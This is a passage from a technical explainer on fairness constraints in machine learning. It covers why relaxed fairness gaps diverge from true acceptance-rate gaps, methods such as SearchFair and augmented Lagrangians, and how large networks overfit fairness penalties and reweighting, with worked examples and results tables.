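| Correlation tuning | Any learner that takes group as an input | Yes | Yes | One fit |
| Group thresholds (post-processing) | Any model that outputs a score | Only to set the thresholds | Yes | No retraining |

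## When the approximate constraint is met and the true one is not

Most methods that build fairness into the training objective train the model on a relaxation of the fairness gap, in the hope that closing the relaxed gap will also close the real one. But the relaxed gap can be exactly zero while the model approves one group three times as often as the other. The relaxation can also exclude models that have no real gap, so that the developer gives up accuracy without gaining any fairness.

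### Replacing the step

Each decision is a step function of a person's score f, equal to 0 up to the threshold (zero here) and 1 above it, so the gap gives an optimiser no slope to follow. Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk (2024) point out in *Fair and Accurate Regression* that solving the problem exactly is NP-hard even for linear models. Exact methods are therefore practical only on small datasets.

A relaxation replaces the step with a function φ that an optimiser can follow, and compares the groups' averages of φ(f) instead of their acceptance rates. Common choices are:

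- The linear relaxation, φ(f) = f. The constraints of Zafar and colleagues and of Donini and colleagues both have this form, up to a constant factor.
- The convex-concave relaxation, φ(f) = min(0, f), which ignores how far above the threshold an accepted person is. The resulting constraint isn't convex, so a solver may stop at a local optimum.
- The sigmoid, φ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. It resembles the step more closely, but it isn't convex either.

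Zhang, Wu and Wu (2019), in *Fairness-aware Classification*, use two functions instead of one. They write the gap as group A's acceptance rate plus group B's rejection rate, minus 1. Replacing each step function with max(0, 1 + f), which is never below it, gives an upper bound on the gap, and replacing it with min(1, f), which is never above it, gives a lower bound. Limiting both bounds keeps the problem convex.

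Groups A and B each have four applicants. Group A's scores are 3, −1, −1 and −1, and group B's are 1, 1, 1 and −3. Both groups average 0, but the model accepts 25% of group A and 75% of group B. If every score rises by 2, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold by 2, the model accepts all of group A and still accepts 75% of group B.

| Group A minus group B | Original scores | All scores raised by 2 |
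|---|---|---|
| True gap | −0.50 | +0.25 |
| Linear | 0 | 0 |
| Convex-concave | 0 | +0.25 |
| Lower and upper bounds | −2 to +1 | −2 to +2.5 |
| Sigmoid | −0.12 | +0.01 |
| Sigmoid of 10 × score | −0.50 | +0.25 |

The convex-concave relaxation matches the true gap in the last column only by coincidence. The bounds are useless because the true gap always lies between −1 and 1, and they are no better on other data. For any person's score f, max(0, 1 + f) exceeds min(1, f) by at least 1. The bounds are therefore at least 2 apart when the two groups are added, so no model can have both an upper bound below 1 and a lower bound above −1.

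Formulas can convert a limit on the true gap into limits on the two bounds. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, tried them on a small synthetic dataset, using a version of the method by the same three researchers. When the two limits were equal, no model satisfied the constraints at any value up to 1.13. When one limit was zero, even 1.95 for the other was too strict, although every model's true gap is below 1.95.

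### Why the linear relaxation misses the gap

The table shows the linear relaxation at zero in both columns, and Lohaus and colleagues prove that this is no accident. Write the score as f(x) = g(x) + b, where b is the intercept, the constant that the model adds to everyone's score. With z = 1 for group A and 0 for group B, the covariance is

(1/n) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)(g(xᵢ) + b) = (1/n) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) g(xᵢ) + b · (1/n) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)

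The last sum is zero because deviations from an average always cancel. So b drops out of the constraint, even though it largely determines how many people in each group the model accepts.

The linear relaxation is also sensitive to scores far from the threshold. If the score of the one accepted applicant in group A rises from 3 to 11, the group's average rises by 2 but nobody's decision changes. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) finds that these "large margin points" make unbounded relaxations both less faithful to the true gap and less stable.

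A flexible model has more freedom to change a few scores in this way. Lohaus and colleagues showed this on the Adult census data, using 1,000 training and test records and a kernel classifier that can draw very irregular boundaries. A stricter fairness tolerance reduced the true gap when regularisation, which keeps the model simple, was strong, but had no effect when it was weak. A linear penalty that works in logistic regression can therefore stop working when a developer moves to a more flexible model, even though the relaxed gap stays within the tolerance.

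Donini and colleagues give a condition under which the relaxed and true gaps are close. But the condition is not convex, so they check it only after training, when a developer can already measure the true gap by counting the model's decisions.

The clearest measurements come from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Lohaus and colleagues used 38 labels, such as "black hair" and "eyeglasses", to predict whether a person is smiling, with sex as the protected attribute. They trained on 10,000 images, set the tolerance to zero and repeated each run ten times. The table gives the average test results for demographic parity with linear models. SearchFair is Lohaus and colleagues' own method.

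| Method | True gap | Relaxed gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.25 | 0.51 | 16% |
| Zafar and colleagues | 0.21 | 0.02 | 16% |
| Donini and colleagues | 0.22 | 0.02 | 15% |
| SearchFair | 0.02 | 0.42 | 19% |

Zafar and colleagues' constraint removed 96% of the relaxed gap but only 16% of the true gap. SearchFair's models were close to parity but had a relaxed gap of 0.42, so a strict linear constraint would have ruled them out.

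More flexible kernels usually made the linear constraints work worse, most visibly on Adult and on Dutch census data. On CelebA, however, the true gap under Zafar and colleagues' constraint fell to 0.17. Choosing the other settings for fairness as well as accuracy also helped the linear methods. Lohaus and colleagues object that it is then unclear whether the relaxation or the selection produced the fairness. That seems right, though a lender might care only that the model is fair.

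### SearchFair and its conditions

SearchFair keeps a convex relaxation but no longer relies on its value as a measure of fairness. It minimises

L(f) + λR(f) + βΩ(f)

where R is a convex approximation of the signed gap (group A minus group B, with no absolute value) and Ω penalises complexity. At λ = 0 the model might favour group A, and at a large enough λ it favours group B. SearchFair trains a model at the midpoint, counts its actual decisions on the training data, and keeps the half of the range in which the gap changes sign. Ten halvings of the range from 0 to 1 locate λ to within about 0.001.

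The search fails if the gap jumps over zero, as it did at λ = 0.4 in the loan example. Lohaus and colleagues prove that the true gap changes continuously with λ under these main conditions:

- The objective is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. A squared penalty on the weights ensures this.
- R stays within fixed limits, as it does for linear models when the features are bounded.
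- A small change in the model makes only a small change in each prediction.
- Almost nobody scores exactly zero, and each group's data has a probability density.

The developer also needs two values of λ at which the gap has opposite signs. Some value between them then gives a gap of exactly zero. The theorem applies to the whole population, while the algorithm counts decisions in a sample, so sampling error remains. The theorem also doesn't guarantee accuracy. On Adult, SearchFair and the other methods reached demographic parity by moving close to a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same answer.

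Bendekgey and Sudderth (2021), in *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints*, show that a second value of λ may not exist. Suppose a yes-or-no feature is 5 percentage points more common in group A, and 2% of all applicants both have the feature and repaid. Lowering the feature's weight by one unit subtracts 0.05λ from a linear penalty and adds at most 0.02 to the average log loss, because the loss rises only for repayers with that feature. If λ exceeds 0.4, the penalty always falls by more than the loss rises. The objective then has no minimum, and training drives the weight towards minus infinity.

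On Adult, the protective-service job feature triggers this breakdown at λ ≈ 0.066, before the linear relaxation has closed the gap. SearchFair's experiments avoided the problem by using the upper bound built from max(0, 1 + f), which is bounded below. The objection therefore applies to the claim that almost any convex relaxation will work. The continuity proof also doesn't cover neural networks, because their loss isn't convex.

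### Fair, but less accurate than necessary

A relaxation that is so strict that it rules out fair classifiers is harder to notice, because the trained model passes a fairness audit. Zhang and colleagues give a small dataset on which a classifier has a true gap of 0 but a gap of 0.5 under a linear relaxation. Training under that constraint would exclude this classifier and produce another, possibly less accurate one.

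Bendekgey and Sudderth measured such a loss on synthetic data with two features. Ordinary logistic regression had 89% accuracy and a gap of 33 points. With the linear relaxation, and λ set to reduce the true gap to 3 points, accuracy was 74%. They then added one extreme record from group B, which the ordinary model already classified correctly, and searched for λ again. The gap was again 3 points, but accuracy fell to 53%. With a smooth upper bound in place of the linear relaxation, accuracy stayed at 74%.

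To measure how much accuracy a relaxation loses, one needs the best model under the true constraint. Deza and colleagues compute it with mixed-integer optimisation, which represents each decision as a variable z that must be 0 or 1. Solvers for such problems begin by allowing z to be a fraction. In the obvious formulation this step is useless, because setting every z to ½ gives an apparent gap of zero for any model, including the unfair one. Deza and colleagues show that the linear relaxation and the upper-and-lower-bound method are both closely related to this weak formulation. Their stronger version links each z to the person's prediction loss as well as their score, so it accounts for fairness and accuracy together.

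On a two-feature example, the older relaxations reached their minimum near the model with all weights at zero, which is fair only because it gives everyone the same score. The stronger formulation stayed closer to the true objective and found a better trade-off at every penalty strength tested.

Deza and colleagues then fitted logistic regression to 1,000 CelebA images, using half of them for training. The exact method took a few minutes and gave a better trade-off on the training data than any convex method. The convex methods also could not reduce the gap below certain levels, however strict the setting.

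The exact method did less well on new images. A constraint at a single threshold tends to leave many people with scores close to zero, where a small change in their features reverses the decision. The older relaxations discourage this because they respond to distance from the threshold. Deza and colleagues therefore required parity at several thresholds. With 15 of them, their convex method performed about as well as the exact one on test data and reached smaller gaps than the other convex methods could. So a relaxation that follows the training gap more closely isn't necessarily better in deployment. This was a small test on linear models, and the exact method had difficulty with more than 100 records when enforcing fairness at about 40 thresholds.

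### Closer relaxations

Bendekgey and Sudderth propose three replacements for the linear relaxation, all suitable for neural networks. One of them, the log-sigmoid difference, is equivalent to reweighting. For demographic parity, it gives group A's positives a weight of 1 − λ/p and its negatives 1 + λ/p, where p is the group's share of the data, and reverses the signs for group B. For the 1,000 loan applicants and λ = 0.12, the weights are 0.8, 1.2, 1.3 and 0.7, the same as in the reductions method. The objective cannot break down while λ is no larger than the smaller group's share. There is no strong guarantee about the true gap, so the developer tries a series of values for λ and counts the decisions each time.

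The log-sigmoid sum is a smooth upper bound on the gap, so making it small guarantees a small gap. It penalises confident scores, which probably explains why training with it gave worse predicted probabilities. The sigmoid also has a guarantee but isn't convex, and training with it gave slightly lower accuracy on large datasets.

These differences mattered more for deep networks than for logistic regression. On CelebA images, a network trained with the linear relaxation failed almost immediately, with an average log-likelihood 1,000 times worse than those of the competing methods. A network learns its own features, so it can learn one that lowers the penalty without changing many decisions. SearchFair does not solve this problem for images, because its guarantee requires a convex model, and the kernel models it used on another set of face photographs were much less accurate than the networks.

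Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, combine a close approximation of the step with a hard limit. Suppose φ(f) is within γ of 0 for everyone the model rejects and within γ of 1 for everyone it accepts. If the relaxed gap is at most ε, they put the true training gap at no more than ε + γ. Working through the worst case gives a slightly larger bound of (ε + γ)/(1 − γ), which is 7.4 points instead of 7 when ε = 0.02 and γ = 0.05. The result doesn't apply to the linear relaxation because its scores are unbounded.

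Multiplying the score by a constant before applying φ reduces γ. In the scores example, a factor of 10 moved the sigmoid's value from −0.12 to −0.50, the true value. Larger factors make the curve steeper, leaving almost no gradient away from the threshold. This ought to make training harder, but Khatti and colleagues did not have this problem and got better results with larger factors.

### Training that does not settle

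Constrained training usually adjusts the penalty λ during training, raising it while the gap is too large and lowering it once the model overshoots. This process may never converge. In the loan example, group A leads by 25 points when λ is just below 0.4, and group B leads by 50 when it is just above. If each round changes λ in proportion to the current gap, one round above 0.4 reverses two rounds below it, and training cycles forever. The gap averaged over the rounds is still zero, which is why the reductions method returns a random mixture of its models.

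Chen, Wang and Kolar (2020), in *Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints*, note that a single model satisfying both the accuracy and the fairness guarantees may not exist. Their algorithm updates the network using a convex relaxation and updates the multipliers using the true counts, much as FairGBM does. They prove that if the network has two layers, is wide enough and stays near its starting weights, a model drawn at random from the training run is, on average, nearly fair and nearly as accurate as the best network that meets the relaxed constraint. That network may be less accurate than the best one that meets the true constraint.

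Deza and colleagues examined a mixture of models produced by the reductions method for regression. The mixture often used accurate but less fair models and rarely used fair but inaccurate ones.

An alternative, the augmented Lagrangian, adds a penalty proportional to the square of the constraint violation, which damps the swings. In the fairness experiments in *AL-CoLe* (2025), ordinary Lagrangian training oscillated. The augmented version was smoother, and its final model was slightly more accurate and closer to meeting the constraints. Randomising over the ordinary run's models worked about as well but required storing and deploying all of them.

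*Stochastic Augmented Lagrangian Framework with Second-Order Convergence Guarantees for Nonconvex Expectation-Constrained Optimization* (2026) presents a newer algorithm and proves that it converges on non-convex problems. The algorithm also converged when tested on a fairness-constrained classifier, but that test expressed the constraint through predicted probabilities. Convergence therefore shows only that the algorithm solved the relaxed problem, and the developer still has to count the classifier's actual decisions to check whether they meet the true constraint.

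### The 2025 benchmark

Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, compared several such algorithms on US census data. They found no existing algorithm with guarantees for the full problem, in which the loss and the constraints are non-convex, have kinks and must be estimated from small batches. So they chose the closest candidates:

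- Stochastic Ghost approximates the constraints by straight lines at each step and solves a small optimisation problem to choose a direction.
- ALM is an augmented Lagrangian method. SSL-ALM adds a term that keeps successive models close together.
- Stochastic Switching Subgradient checks the constraint on a batch. It takes a step to reduce the loss if the constraint holds and a step to reduce the violation if it doesn't. It returns a random choice from its later models.

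The main experiment used data on 17,917 people in Oklahoma, with 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing. A small network predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000, which was true of 30.8% of white people and 20.7% of everyone else. The constraint limited the difference between the two groups' average losses. The baselines were ordinary training and training with a fairret penalty on differences in accuracy.

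The table gives test averages over ten runs. With two groups, the parity score is half the demographic parity gap, and the odds score is half the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

| Method | Parity score | Odds score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.098 | 0.155 | 20.9% |
| fairret penalty | 0.091 | 0.141 | 21.1% |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.086 | 0.123 | 23.9% |
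| ALM | 0.058 | 0.114 | 24.4% |
| SSL-ALM | 0.083 | 0.108 | 22.3% |
| Switching Subgradient | 0.103 | 0.168 | 21.2% |

Kliachkin and colleagues consider ALM and SSL-ALM the best compromise. Switching Subgradient's result is the most instructive, because it met the training constraint better than any other method, yet its decisions were no fairer than those of ordinary training. (Kliachkin and colleagues suggest elsewhere that its settings favoured low loss over the constraint, which is hard to reconcile with its meeting the constraint best.) Equal average loss is a different target from equal rates. A model that predicted everyone correctly would have no difference in loss between groups but would still have a demographic parity gap of 10 points.

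A second experiment used Virginia data, with marital status (five categories) as the protected attribute. Ordinary training exceeded the loss limit for widowed, divorced and never-married people. A fixed penalty met every limit in training but eventually exceeded the limit for divorced people on test data. The constrained methods stayed within the limits with about the same overall performance. Their advantage was practical, because the penalty's results depended heavily on λ and finding a good value took extra runs.

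### Checks that expose each failure

A developer can check whether a model is less fair than its relaxed gap suggests by counting decisions in each group on held-out data, at the threshold the lender will use. The developer can also train with several tolerances and see whether the true gap changes, a test the flexible kernel models on Adult would have failed immediately.

Counting decisions won't show whether a fair model is needlessly inaccurate. To find out, the developer has to compare its error with that of a different method at the same true gap. Group-specific thresholds on an ordinary model are the easiest comparison, and for linear models an exact solution on a small sample may be feasible. Log-likelihood can reveal a breakdown that barely affects accuracy. On Adult, only about 4% of people have the protective-service feature, so accuracy barely changed even though the model's probabilities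 for those people became absurd. Retraining without the most extreme records would have revealed the outlier problem.

A large share of scores near zero is a warning sign that the model meets the constraint by placing people just above or below the threshold. If the true gap still swings over the last few hundred updates, training may not have settled. The developer should then test the one model that will go into use, since an average over the run can look fair when the last model isn't.

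### Whether data interventions avoid the problem

Reweighing has no relaxed gap to misread, but it leaves the true gap uncontrolled. Suppose the 1,000 loan applicants have one feature, home ownership:

| Group and label | Owners | Renters | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 250 | 50 | 0.8 |
| A, defaulted | 200 | 100 | 1.2 |
| B, repaid | 60 | 40 | 1.6 |
| B, defaulted | 40 | 260 | 0.8 |

Before reweighing, 56% of owners repaid, so the most accurate model approves owners and rejects renters. It approves 75% of group A and 25% of group B. Reweighing makes the repayment rate 40% in both groups, but the weighted rate among owners is still above half, at 52%, so the model makes the same decisions and the approval gap remains 50 points. When Bendekgey and Sudderth included reweighing as a baseline, it often reduced the gap only slightly. They describe reweighing as fixing the multiplier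 from the data before training, when the right value depends on the model.

Some data interventions fail in exactly the same way as the linear relaxation. At full strength, the correlation remover leaves every feature uncorrelated with group, so any linear model trained on the result has the same average score in both groups. The acceptance rates can still differ, as in the scores example, where the averages were equal but the rates were 25% and 75%.

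Changing the data can guarantee fairness, but only under a demanding condition. The largest gap that any classifier could produce from the features, in either group's favour, must be within the tolerance. Every classifier that uses those features is then fair on that data, whatever its model class. Zhang and colleagues show that the largest gap in group A's favour comes from the classifier that accepts everyone whose features make them at least as likely to belong to group A as a random member of the population. In their example, 51% of male applicants and 48% of female applicants have high grades, so no admission rule that uses only grades can produce a gap of more than 3 points. Among the loan applicants, the largest possible gap is 50 points. Reweighing can't reduce it, because the weights don't change who owns a home. A developer would have to alter or remove the home-ownership feature,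 which would also remove most of the information about who repays.

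## Controlled experiments on model size: fair in training, unfair on test data

Counting a model's decisions on its training data shows whether a relaxation has worked on that data. But a large neural network can have no gap between groups on its training data and still have a gap of 50 percentage points on new people. Data interventions have a related weakness, because a network that fits its training data perfectly may make much the same decisions however the developer weights the examples.

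### Why a perfect fit switches off the penalty

Suppose a network trains on the 1,000 loan applicants until it reproduces every label. It approves all 300 repayers in group A and all 100 in group B, and rejects everyone who defaulted. The true positive rate is 100% in both groups and the false positive rate is 0%, so the equality of opportunity and equalised odds gaps are both zero. A penalty on either gap has nothing left to reduce, however large λ is. A penalty on the difference in average loss has almost nothing to reduce either, because both averages are close to zero.

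Suppose the network approves 90% of new repayers in group A but only 60% in group B, which had a third as many repayers in the training data. The training objective doesn't reflect this 30-point gap.

Demographic parity doesn't have this problem because it ignores the labels. The same network still has its 25-point gap in approval rates on the training data, and a parity penalty can reduce it. But that doesn't guarantee parity on new applicants. A flexible network could close the training gap by learning to approve 100 particular defaulters in group B, without changing how it treats anyone else.

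A penalty on error rates acts early in training, while the network still makes mistakes, so it might steer the network towards a fairer solution. Experiments are needed to show whether it does.

### Penalties on deep networks

In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) tested several changes to the training objective on two image tasks. One task was detecting five conditions in chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network scores a random positive case above a random negative one, and fairness by the difference in AUC between men and women.

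One penalty targeted the difference in average loss, another equalised odds, and the third a version of demographic parity. A further method, min-max training, reduces the loss of whichever sex currently has the higher loss. The three penalties were also computed on the validation images instead of the training images, because the network would not already fit the validation images perfectly. The table gives the AUC gap, averaged over the five conditions.

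| Method | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equal loss penalty | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalised odds penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Demographic parity penalty | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| Min-max training | 0.052 | 0.008 | 0.049 |
| Equal loss, on validation images | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.062 |
| Equalised odds, on validation images | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.091 |
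| Demographic parity, on validation images | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.054 |

Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that the networks overfit the fairness objectives and that penalties can make test fairness worse. The training column fits the first claim, since ordinary training already left almost no gap to penalise. The second claim is less certain because the test set has only 234 images, whereas the validation set has about 44,700. For the methods that didn't train on the validation images, those images are a much better test, and the gap on them barely changed. The experiment is also weak evidence about demographic parity, because a network can rank men and women equally well and still flag one sex more often.

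Only the equal loss penalty appeared to work. For consolidation (fluid or other material filling part of the lung), it cut the test gap from 0.088 to 0.016. But differences between age groups grew, a side effect known as fairness gerrymandering.

The second task, face recognition, gave clearer results. The network learned to tell 9,177 celebrities apart and then had to match photographs of 1,000 people it had never seen. It was more accurate for men, so Cherepanova and colleagues changed training to require a wider separation between women's faces. The accuracy gap fell from 6.3 points to 1.4 on new photographs of the people in the training set, but rose from 4.2 points to 8.1 on new people.

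Using an adversary to remove information about sex from the network's features did no better. A classifier that had guessed sex from those features with 97% accuracy could no longer do so. But when the method altered the features for women's faces, the accuracy gap between men and women grew from 4.6 points to 8.4. Altering the features for men's faces shrank the gap to 1.8 points, but mainly by lowering men's accuracy from 94.1% to 87.7%, and women's accuracy also fell.

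Oddly, a crude data intervention worked better here. Labeling 30% of the men's training photographs with another man's name reduced the gap from 4.6 points to 3 and slightly raised women's accuracy. Random label changes on the X-rays gave erratic results and lowered AUC, so the method does not work reliably across datasets.

### Varying the size of the network

If perfect fit is the cause, a penalty should work on small networks and stop working as they grow. Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, tested this with MinDiff, a penalty that ships with Google's TensorFlow library. Training minimises

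L_P + λ · MMD(scores of group A's positives, scores of group B's positives)

where L_P is the ordinary prediction loss. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures the distance between two distributions of scores and is zero when they coincide. If the network gives every positive example a score of 1, both distributions sit at 1 and the penalty vanishes.

The experiments used two datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The network must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background serves as the protected attribute. In CelebA, the network predicts whether a celebrity has blond hair, and the protected attribute is sex. Only 6% of the blond people are men, and ordinary networks fail to identify a far larger share of blond men than of blond women.

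Veldanda and colleagues varied the width of the networks (the number of features or channels). The Waterbirds models fitted the training data perfectly at widths of 400 and above, and the CelebA networks did so at widths of 11 and above. The table gives the equality of opportunity gap on CelebA test images, which is the difference in false negative rate between blond men and blond women.

| Width | Perfect fit in training | Gap without MinDiff | Gap with MinDiff, λ = 1.5 |
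|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | 48.8 points | 37.1 points |
| 9 | No | 44.8 points | 42.4 points |
| 13 | Yes | 42.8 points | 43.1 points |
| 64 | Yes | 42.5 points | 41.6 points |

In the large networks, the training gap reached zero after about 20,000 of the 48,000 training steps, and MinDiff had no further effect. The pattern was the same on Waterbirds. On CelebA, the effect was already weak at a width of 9, so it faded gradually instead of stopping where the networks began to fit the training data perfectly. Even at its best, MinDiff left a gap of 37 points.

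Veldanda and colleagues then tried four ways of preventing a perfect fit:

- Weight decay penalises large parameters.
- Early stopping ends training when the loss on validation data starts to rise.
- Flooding replaces L_P with |L_P − b| + b. Whenever the prediction loss drops below b, training pushes it back up, so it never reaches zero.
- Smaller batches make each training step noisier.

They set a separate threshold for each sex so that the gap was at most 10 points, then compared the error that remained. These CelebA results are in percent, with λ = 1.5 wherever MinDiff appears.

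| Method | Width 5 | Width 19 | Width 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.92 | 6.51 | 5.76 |
| MinDiff | 6.36 | 6.54 | 6.07 |
| MinDiff, weight decay 0.001 | 5.82 | 6.53 | 5.08 |
| MinDiff, weight decay 0.1 | 6.15 | 5.82 | 6.57 |
| MinDiff, early stopping | 6.37 | 5.63 | 4.70 |
| MinDiff, flooding at 0.1 | 6.30 | 5.25 | 4.67 |

On its own, MinDiff did worse than setting two thresholds on an ordinary network. With early stopping or flooding, the largest network became the best of all. At width 64, stopping when the total loss (including the penalty) rose gave an error of 6.80%, compared with 4.70% for stopping on the prediction loss alone. On Waterbirds, flooding helped only slightly, while early stopping and weight decay worked well. Smaller batches helped only near the point of perfect fit.

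The table doesn't include a network with early stopping or flooding but no MinDiff, so the gain might come entirely from the regularisation. Experiments with a different fairness objective suggest that regularisation is not the only cause.

### GroupDRO and regularisation

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or GroupDRO, minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

min over f, max over g: L_g(f)

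GroupDRO keeps a weight for each group. It raises the weight of groups with high loss and scales each training step by the weight of the example's group. Because these weights depend on the model's losses, GroupDRO is an intervention on the training objective.

GroupDRO faces the same obstacle as MinDiff, because a network with no loss on any training example has no loss on its worst group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested it on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, a language task in which the network judges whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. Each group was a combination of label and attribute, so the worst group in CelebA was blond men, and accuracy on that group is the true positive rate for men. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group, first for ordinary training and then for GroupDRO.

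| Regularisation | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% / 76.9% | 41.1% / 41.1% | 65.7% / 66.4% |
| Strong weight decay | 21.3% / 84.6% | 37.8% / 86.7% | No benefit |
| Early stopping | 6.7% / 86.0% | 25.0% / 88.3% | 66.0% / 77.7% |

With standard settings, every network fitted its training data almost perfectly, and GroupDRO brought no improvement on CelebA. Strong weight decay meant 1,000 times the usual amount for CelebA and 10,000 times for Waterbirds. For the image tasks, stronger regularisation made *ordinary* training worse for the worst group, because when a network can't fit every example, ordinary training puts the errors on the smallest group. So at least for GroupDRO, the gain came from combining regularisation with a fairness objective.

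Regularisation still left small groups at a disadvantage. On Waterbirds with strong weight decay, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, which has 56 training images, but only 1 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant. This gives small groups more weight in training, and it raised the worst group's accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

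### Overfitting to demographic parity

A network can overfit a fairness criterion without fitting every label, and this applies to demographic parity too. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, define the fairness generalisation error as the expected gap on new data minus the gap on the training data, and prove upper limits on it. For demographic parity and fixed group sizes, the simplest version is

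error ≤ (1/(n_A + 2) + 1/(n_B + 2)) · √(n · I(W; V) / 2)

Here n_A and n_B are the group sizes, n is their total, W is the trained model, and V is the features and group membership of the people in the training data. I(W; V) is the mutual information between W and V, roughly how much someone could learn about those people by inspecting the model. It is zero if the model does not depend on its training data and large if the model memorises it.

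With I = 0.1 and 1,000 applicants, the bound is 2.8 points for two groups of 500, 2.9 points for groups of 600 and 400, and 7.7 points for groups of 900 and 100. If I and the groups' proportions stay the same, quadrupling the data halves the bound.

For equalised odds, the bound depends on the smallest combination of group and label. In the loan data that is group B's 100 repayers, and the bound is almost five times the one for demographic parity at the same mutual information. (Part of the difference arises because the equalised odds measure adds two gaps together.)

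A large network can reveal so much about its training data that the bound exceeds 100 points and becomes uninformative. Laakom and colleagues therefore derive tighter versions. The tightest pairs each training example with an unused one and measures how much a single number, a difference between fairness gaps, reveals about which example the network trained on. On COMPAS, this version followed the measured error closely.

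In the COMPAS experiments, every method had a larger generalisation error when data was scarce. Some penalties slightly reduced this error compared with ordinary training, while others increased it, sometimes doubling it. A penalty can therefore lower the training gap while making it a worse guide to the test gap.

The theory suggests balancing the groups, so Laakom and colleagues drew half of every training batch from each group. This combines a simple data intervention with a change to the training objective. The table gives the demographic parity gap between men and women on COMPAS test data, without and with balancing.

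| Penalty | 250 training examples | 2,500 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| DiffDP (difference in average predictions) | 0.056 / 0.042 | 0.026 / 0.003 |
| HSIC (statistical dependence on group) | 0.101 / 0.059 | 0.098 / 0.008 |
| Prejudice Remover (information about group) | 0.128 / 0.106 | 0.136 / 0.126 |

Balancing helped in every case, at best by a factor of about ten, but it's less clear that it worked by reducing overfitting. Without balancing, the HSIC gap was about 0.10 with both 250 and 2,500 examples, so a shortage of data can't have been the main problem. Balanced batches may instead have helped by making the penalty's estimate of the gap more accurate at each step.

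### Why weights on the training data fade

Reweighing relies on the model making errors on the training data, even though it has no penalty term that can become inactive. If every example's loss is close to zero, multiplying some of the losses by 4 changes very little.

Take one defaulter with a value of 0 on some feature and one repayer with a value of 10. The model's score is s(x − b), where b is the cutoff for approval and s is the steepness. If the repayer's weight is w times the defaulter's, the cutoff with the lowest loss is approximately

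b = 5 − ln(w) / (2s)

With w = 4 and s = 0.5, the cutoff is 3.6, so the extra weight favours people like the repayer. But because the model already classifies both people correctly, training can keep lowering the loss by increasing s. The cutoff is 4.86 at s = 5 and 4.99 at s = 50, almost the midpoint between the two people, so the weights hardly matter by then. In general, the boundary approaches the one with the widest margin between the classes, which depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights.

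Earlier theorems had established this for linear networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested it on realistic ones. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other, in either direction. The weights had a strong effect early on. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear relation to the share of test images that the network labelled as dogs. Networks with 17 different weightings agreed on 82% of test images on average, while networks with the same weighting but different random starting points agreed on 78%. (The first figure is somewhat flattering, because it compares majority votes over nine runs.)

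Removing training images from one class changed the predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate didn't undo the change. These experiments weighted classes instead of protected groups, but the mechanism is the same. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later analyzed the effect formally for deep networks in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

The effect of the weights fades slowly. Developers typically fine-tune BERT, a language model, for three or four passes through the data, but Byrd and Lipton needed more than 100 before its predictions settled. Reweighing can therefore still work in a short fine-tuning run. Weight decay also preserved some of the effect, presumably because it limits s, whereas dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. The influence of the fairness weights therefore depends on a setting that developers usually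 choose for other reasons. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) also found that the effect faded on synthetic data and images. On easily separable data, it found that even weight decay made little difference by the end of training.

### Dropping examples instead of weighting them

*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) varied the size of the network while giving every group the same total weight. On CelebA, the smallest network had an error of 25.6% on its worst group. That error rose with size and exceeded 60% for networks that fitted the training data perfectly, even though average error fell.

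Subsampling discards examples at random until every group is the same size as the smallest. On CelebA, this left only 3.4% of the training images. A large network trained on them had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best network trained on all the images with weighted examples had a similar average error, 11.3%, but a much higher worst-group error. With subsampling, larger networks had lower error both for the worst group and on average.

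Their explanation is that large networks tend to settle on solutions that require little memorising. Suppose the background matches the bird in 2,700 of 3,000 photographs. A network that relies on the background has to memorise the 300 exceptions. If the bird's own features are hard to read in a fifth of all photographs, a network that relies on the bird has to memorise 600, so using the background is easier. After subsampling, 300 matching and 300 exceptional photographs remain. Relying on the background still means memorising 300, but relying on the bird means memorising only 120. Reweighting can't cause this reversal because it leaves the number of photographs unchanged.

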